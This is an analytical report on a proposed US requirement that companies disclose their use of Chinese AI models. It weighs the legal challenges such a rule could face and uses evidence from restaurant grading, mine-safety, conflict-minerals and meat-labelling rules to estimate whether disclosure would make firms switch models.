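Companies challenging a notice would try to show that officials wanted to shame them. Reuters did not attribute the phrase "name and shame" to any official, so its story alone would be weak evidence in court. In the California case, xAI argued that AB 2013's real purpose was to attack biased data, and cited language from the law's supporters. Bernal replied that the language came from a trade union federation's arguments and was not in the law. A judge could similarly discount Moolenaar's statements if an agency wrote the rule.

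Statements by Bessent, Kratsios or the agency would be harder to dismiss. An agency must give its real reasons for a rule. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court kept a citizenship question off the census because the government's explanation for it was contrived. If the Treasury claimed that it only wanted to inform customers, while its officials discussed in emails how to embarrass Airbnb, a company could challenge the rule on the same ground. A statute passed by Congress would be harder to challenge this way, because courts seldom strike down a statute over the private motives of those who voted for it.

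If officials admitted that the notice was meant to drive customers away, they would avoid the charge of pretence but create another problem. In the conflict minerals case, the judges accepted that making a company condemn itself may change behaviour more effectively than a government statement, but they thought this made the requirement "more constitutionally offensive, not less so". In a brief in the Texas food case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) similarly argues that a government script is controversial when it seeks to "countermand a proposed commercial transaction". A notice openly designed to drive customers away would fit that description.

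A disclosure requirement can still be constitutional even if the government wants it to discourage a purchase. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld graphic cigarette warnings under *Zauderer*, although they are meant to discourage smoking. But those warnings describe scientifically established harms. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court even allowed the government to classify three Canadian films as "political propaganda" under a law on foreign agents, partly because the law defined the term neutrally and exhibitors could add their own explanations. A notice about Chinese AI models would be easier to defend if Airbnb could add that its model runs in the United States and sends nothing to Alibaba.

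An older case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), weighs against the government's power to require disclosure. The Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver foreign "communist political propaganda", such as the Peking Review. The justices thought many people would be afraid to put such a request on record. A company choosing software has a much weaker claim than a citizen choosing what to read, but its lawyers could argue that the government was again using embarrassment to limit something it had not banned.

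The government could avoid most of these arguments by publishing its own list of companies that use Chinese models, based on confidential reports required by the Treasury or Commerce. Companies could not easily claim that they had been made to condemn themselves, because the government would be making the statement. They could still object if the list revealed business secrets, since the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to release confidential commercial information without legal authority. The administration might therefore need Congress to authorise the list.

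## Whether disclosure would change what companies do

The disclosure plan has not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure its results. The best available guide is earlier rules that made companies disclose other things, such as kitchen hygiene, mine accidents and the origin of minerals or meat. None of those rules closely matches a notice about an AI model, and their results range from a sharp change in companies' behaviour to no change that researchers could detect.

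### How disclosure puts pressure on a company

Disclosure can change what companies do because people read it and react. Customers may buy elsewhere, investors may sell their shares, and officials may ask awkward questions. A company that expects these reactions may also drop its Chinese model shortly before the first notice is due, and would then have nothing to disclose.

Disclosure could lead Airbnb to give up Qwen either because it lost bookings or because its managers feared losing them. The fear could be enough even if few guests ever read the notice, but it would probably fade if the first companies to post notices came to no harm.

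Some American companies have already faced bad publicity over Chinese models, and most kept using them. Airbnb, by its own account, still used a few in November 2026, a year after its chief executive's remark about Qwen. Anysphere stayed with Kimi for Composer 2.5 despite the embarrassment over Composer 2. The Federal Register's Qwen-powered search tool disappeared amid similar publicity, but a government agency has more reason than a company to fear being accused of using Chinese technology.

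These are only a few cases, and Airbnb may have cut back without saying so. A notice beside the chat window would also reach many more customers than a congressional press release.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County is the best-known example of disclosure working. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998 inspectors issued cards with an A for scores of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

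In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied the inspection scores and tax records of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their grade cards later than others did, which helped them separate the effect of compulsory cards from that of voluntary ones. Compulsory cards raised scores by 5.3% on average.

The cards also affected where people ate. Before 1998, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. When restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

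Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie cited a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness as evidence of cleaner kitchens, but that finding is now disputed. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions were already falling. The original method also produced similar "effects" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

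In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or revenue, so the evidence that the cards influenced customers is stronger than the evidence that they made food safer.

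Grades can also become less informative over time. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* draws on more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. His research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

Leslie told UCLA that the Los Angeles cards worked because they were easy to understand and people saw them before deciding whether to go in. A guest who asks Airbnb's assistant for a refund has already booked, and probably didn't consider the assistant when choosing a flat.

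The cards also helped good restaurants more than they hurt bad ones. A notice that a company uses Chinese AI would have no equivalent of an A grade, although a rival could advertise that it used only American models.

Leslie has also cautioned that ratings work less well when customers want different things. His example, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), was health insurance, where one person wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price. Buyers of coding tools differ in a similar way, since one might reject a tool because it contains Kimi while another might be pleased to get a capable model cheaply.

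### Mine accidents in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a law mainly about financial regulation, requires listed mining companies to include their injuries and safety citations in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when they receive an "imminent danger order". The mine safety regulator already published all this information on its website, so the law only gave people another place to find it.

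Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. The sample included 151 owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to the University of Chicago business school's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Productivity also fell by 0.9%.

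Some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company reported a danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds reduced their ownership more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points more negative when a citation appeared in both places. The researchers thought investors might not know about the regulator's website, or might find its data hard to use.

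This result weakens the argument that Airbnb's use of Qwen is already public and a notice would therefore be pointless. Repeating a public fact can matter if it reaches people who had missed it and who have money at stake. A line in an annual report might therefore have more effect than a notice on a website.

But mining investors had a strong reason to care, since accidents can lead to lawsuits and closures. Most companies' use of a Chinese model is too minor to worry shareholders in the same way.

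### Conflict minerals

The conflict minerals rule is the closest of these to the AI plan in purpose, because Congress wanted to discourage a kind of purchase without banning it. The rule covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and listed companies filed their first reports in 2014. They still had to file in June 2026, though with relief from enforcement of some provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

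Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin (2025) report in *Supply Chain Due Diligence* that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the region fell by 76% after the law passed. Major buyers began avoiding the region in 2011, three years before the first filings were due, so customers' reactions to the filings can't have caused the early fall. Fear of future trouble is a better explanation, although the Congolese government's six-month suspension of mining in the east from September 2010 may have contributed.

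There is little sign that customers or investors punished companies after their conflict-minerals filings appeared. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, examined three years of filings and found that companies reporting a higher risk of using conflict minerals had higher revenues and better share performance than those reporting a lower risk. The number of companies reporting a higher risk did not fall.

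These are correlations, so they don't show that admitting a risk raised a company's sales. Maciá suggests that readers may have taken a frank filing as a sign of an honest or profit-minded company. In a smaller group of companies, those with better scores from the campaign organisation Responsible Sourcing Network also had higher revenues. A trusted outsider who turns long filings into a simple score may therefore make disclosure more effective.

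Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, found more evidence of public pressure. They counted how often people, not automated programs, downloaded each company's filings. Companies with more of these downloads were more likely to move to smelters that auditors had certified as free of conflict minerals. This supports a rule aimed at famous brands, but a little-known start-up's disclosures might go unread.

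Researchers disagree about whether the rule reduced violence. Baik and colleagues found that conflict in the affected countries' mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no evidence of a reduction in eastern Congo. Its *Conflict Minerals* (2024) links the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace. Baik and colleagues also found weak evidence of more conflict in gold-mining areas. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings.

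The minerals rule's effect on companies' purchases is more relevant to the AI plan than its effect on violence. The rule had a strong but crude effect on purchases, because many companies seem to have stopped buying from the whole region instead of working out which mines were safe. Companies might similarly drop every Chinese model, including ones that testers had found no problem with.

### Country names on meat

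In form, a neutral notice about Qwen would be most like the origin labels that American shops had to put on beef and pork from 2009 to 2015.

Supporters of the labels argued that Americans preferred domestic meat. *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States* (Taylor and Tonsor, 2013) used grocery checkout records to test whether shoppers acted on that preference, and detected no change in demand after the labels appeared. Tonsor later compared demand before, during and after the label law and again concluded that the law had probably made no difference, according to *Mandatory labeling had minimal effect on meat demand*.

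But the labels were expensive. In a 2015 report to Congress, the Agriculture Department's chief economist estimated that origin labelling cost $2.6 billion a year for all the foods it covered, and found little measurable benefit for consumers, according to Food Safety News' *USDA* (2015). The Meat Institute's *New Economic Study Finds Reinstating mCOOL Would Cost Consumers* (2026) estimates that bringing back the beef and pork labels would cost more than $1 billion a year, though the institute represents meat companies that oppose them.

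*USDA Report* attributes some of the cost of the origin labels to storing foreign meat separately, which some companies could not afford. The World Trade Organization found that the labels gave American meat packers a reason to use only domestic animals. So an origin label can change what companies buy even when shoppers ignore it, because the work of keeping records outweighs the benefit of buying the foreign product.

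A software vendor that had to track every Chinese component might make the same choice. The burden would be much smaller for Airbnb because it already knows its assistant runs on Qwen.

### What the more effective rules had in common

The rules differed in how easy the message was to understand, whether anyone with influence cared, and how easily companies could change:

| Rule | Message | Main audience | How a company could change | Result |
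|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | One letter | Diners choosing where to eat | Clean the kitchen | Scores rose and customers favoured A grades |
| Mine-safety records | Injuries and citations | Investors | Spend more on safety | Fewer injuries and citations |
| Conflict minerals | A long report, often inconclusive | Campaigners, investors and large buyers | Buy minerals elsewhere | Exports from the region fell sharply |
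| Meat labels | A country's name | Shoppers | Use domestic animals | No detectable change in demand |

A simple message helps, but the meat labels show that it isn't enough. The minerals reports were hard to read, yet they had a large effect because well-known manufacturers feared the issue and could buy identical tin mined elsewhere. An American model, however, is not a perfect substitute for Qwen or Kimi, especially for a company that has built its tools around one of them.

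Disclosure would probably most affect companies that sell software to cautious organisations, even though Reuters's sources named a consumer brand. Most Airbnb guests have little reason to care which model handles a refund. But a bank's security team may reject any coding tool with a Chinese component, and the bank can choose another vendor. A federal contractor has even more reason to worry because it may face a ban.

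### How people react when they learn that AI was used

Experiments on AI disclosure suggest that some customers would react badly to a notice. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which participants judged people and organisations that had or had not disclosed their use of AI. Participants had less trust in those that disclosed it. This was true for several kinds of work, from writing to data analysis, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

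That last finding fits Anysphere's experience with Composer 2, and it gives companies a reason to disclose their use of a Chinese model if they expect someone to discover it. A company that thinks discovery is unlikely has an incentive not to disclose it.

But the experiments compared AI with no AI, while the plan concerns which AI a company uses. A guest who types a question to Airbnb's assistant usually knows that a machine is answering. The notice would add only that Alibaba developed the underlying model. Researchers could measure the effect of adding this by showing people notices that were identical except that some named Alibaba and others named an American developer.

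People may also say they distrust a product and still use it. In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, even as news reports stressed that it was Chinese. Many of the people who downloaded it were probably curious, and a free app is easy to delete. But they were willing to send their questions straight to a Chinese developer, which Airbnb's guests don't do.

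### What would make a company switch

A company will switch if it expects disclosure to cost more than the Chinese model saves. The cost of disclosure includes lost sales, extra paperwork and time spent answering worried customers. For the first year, the condition is:

D > (A − C) × N + S

Here D is the cost of disclosure, A and C are the American and Chinese models' prices per million tokens, N is the number of tokens in millions, and S is the one-time cost of switching.

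A hypothetical company that uses 400 billion tokens a year would pay $200,000 a year for a Chinese model at $0.50 per million tokens. An American model at $2.00 per million would cost $800,000, or $600,000 more each year. Switching would also cost $300,000 in engineering and testing, so disclosure would have to cost the company more than $900,000 in the first year to make switching worthwhile that year.

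A company that planned three years ahead would spread the switching cost over that period, which lowers the threshold to $700,000 a year. The price gap matters even more. All the figures in this table are invented:

| American price per million tokens | Annual saving from staying | First-year threshold | Annual threshold over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $40,000 | $340,000 | $140,000 |
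| $1.00 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| $2.00 | $600,000 | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| $5.00 | $1,800,000 | $2,100,000 | $1,900,000 |

A good American open model priced at $0.60 instead of $2.00 would therefore lower the first-year threshold by $560,000. Officials might achieve more by helping to create such a model than by making the notice more alarming.

The company's size also matters. If each dollar of lost sales costs the company 20 cents in profit, then at the $2.00 price it would have to lose $4.5 million in sales before switching paid off in the first year. That is 9% of sales for a company that sells $50 million a year, but 0.09% for one that sells $5 billion.

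If the notice reduced sales by 1%, as a C grade did for restaurants in Los Angeles, the smaller company would lose $100,000 in profit and keep the Chinese model, while the larger one would lose $10 million and switch. A large company would probably use more tokens than a small one, but its spending on models would not have to grow as fast as its sales.

At average prices for open and closed models, a company handling as many chats as Airbnb's assistant would save only about $42,000 a year by using an open one. Airbnb could lose that much profit if a small number of guests left. It has still kept Qwen, an open model, through a year of publicity, so it probably either expects almost no guests to leave or values the control that open weights provide much more than the saving on tokens.

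Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin estimate that the minerals rule reduced exports by as much as a 25% tariff would have. As a rough comparison, similar pressure on the invented company would be like raising the Chinese model's price from $0.50 to about $0.63, still less than a third of the American price. Unlike a tariff, a website notice would not affect every buyer equally, but the comparison suggests that pressure strong enough to redirect trade in metals might not outweigh a large gap in AI prices.

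Paperwork could matter more when Chinese models and their alternatives are close in price. The SEC estimated that the minerals rule cost each company roughly $429,000 to $657,000 to set up, and $34,000 to $101,000 a year after that. A similar set-up cost would exceed the $340,000 threshold in the table's first row. But switching would avoid the paperwork only if the rule exempted companies that don't use Chinese models. If every company had to question its vendors to prove that it used none, switching would save little.

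### Hidden models, ignored notices and free advertising

Some companies would respond to a disclosure rule by hiding their Chinese model instead of replacing it. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin attribute about a quarter of the fall in mineral exports to traders who rerouted shipments through places with secretive legal systems. Those places then exported the minerals to countries where American companies had suppliers. An AI company could similarly buy a renamed Chinese model from a vendor that doesn't reveal where the model came from. The company's website would then carry no notice, even though its product still ran on the same Chinese weights.

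Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin warn that a rule is easier to avoid when it covers only direct suppliers. A disclosure rule for AI would have the same weakness if it required a company to ask its vendor for the model's name but did not require the vendor to ask its own suppliers.

Companies may also truthfully report that they don't know. GAO estimated that 62% of the companies that investigated their minerals' origin in detail in 2023 could not determine the source. GAO had put the share at 44% in 2020, and its *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 filings put it at 53%. Sampling error may explain part of the increase, but nine years of reporting had not solved the problem. If an AI rule accepted "origin unknown" as an answer, a vendor that kept poor records could have an advantage over one that disclosed its use of Kimi.

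A disclosure rule can also push companies towards products that are harder to trace, as the minerals rule may have pushed armed groups towards gold. A start-up that didn't want to name Qwen in its disclosure might choose a derivative from an unknown developer. That could be a worse security risk than the original, which many more people have examined.

Too many notices could make readers stop paying attention. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, and signs now appear in ordinary places such as car parks and coffee shops. Businesses tend to warn too often because an unnecessary warning costs little and omitting a required one can lead to a lawsuit. A vague definition of a Chinese model would create the same incentive. Companies unsure whether their vendors used Chinese models would post that they "may use Chinese AI",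 and customers could no longer tell which companies did.

Finally, the notices could be free advertising for Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. A small start-up that saw Harvey or Thomson Reuters on a public list of American companies using Qwen might decide that the model was good enough for its own work, especially if neither company seemed to suffer for using it.
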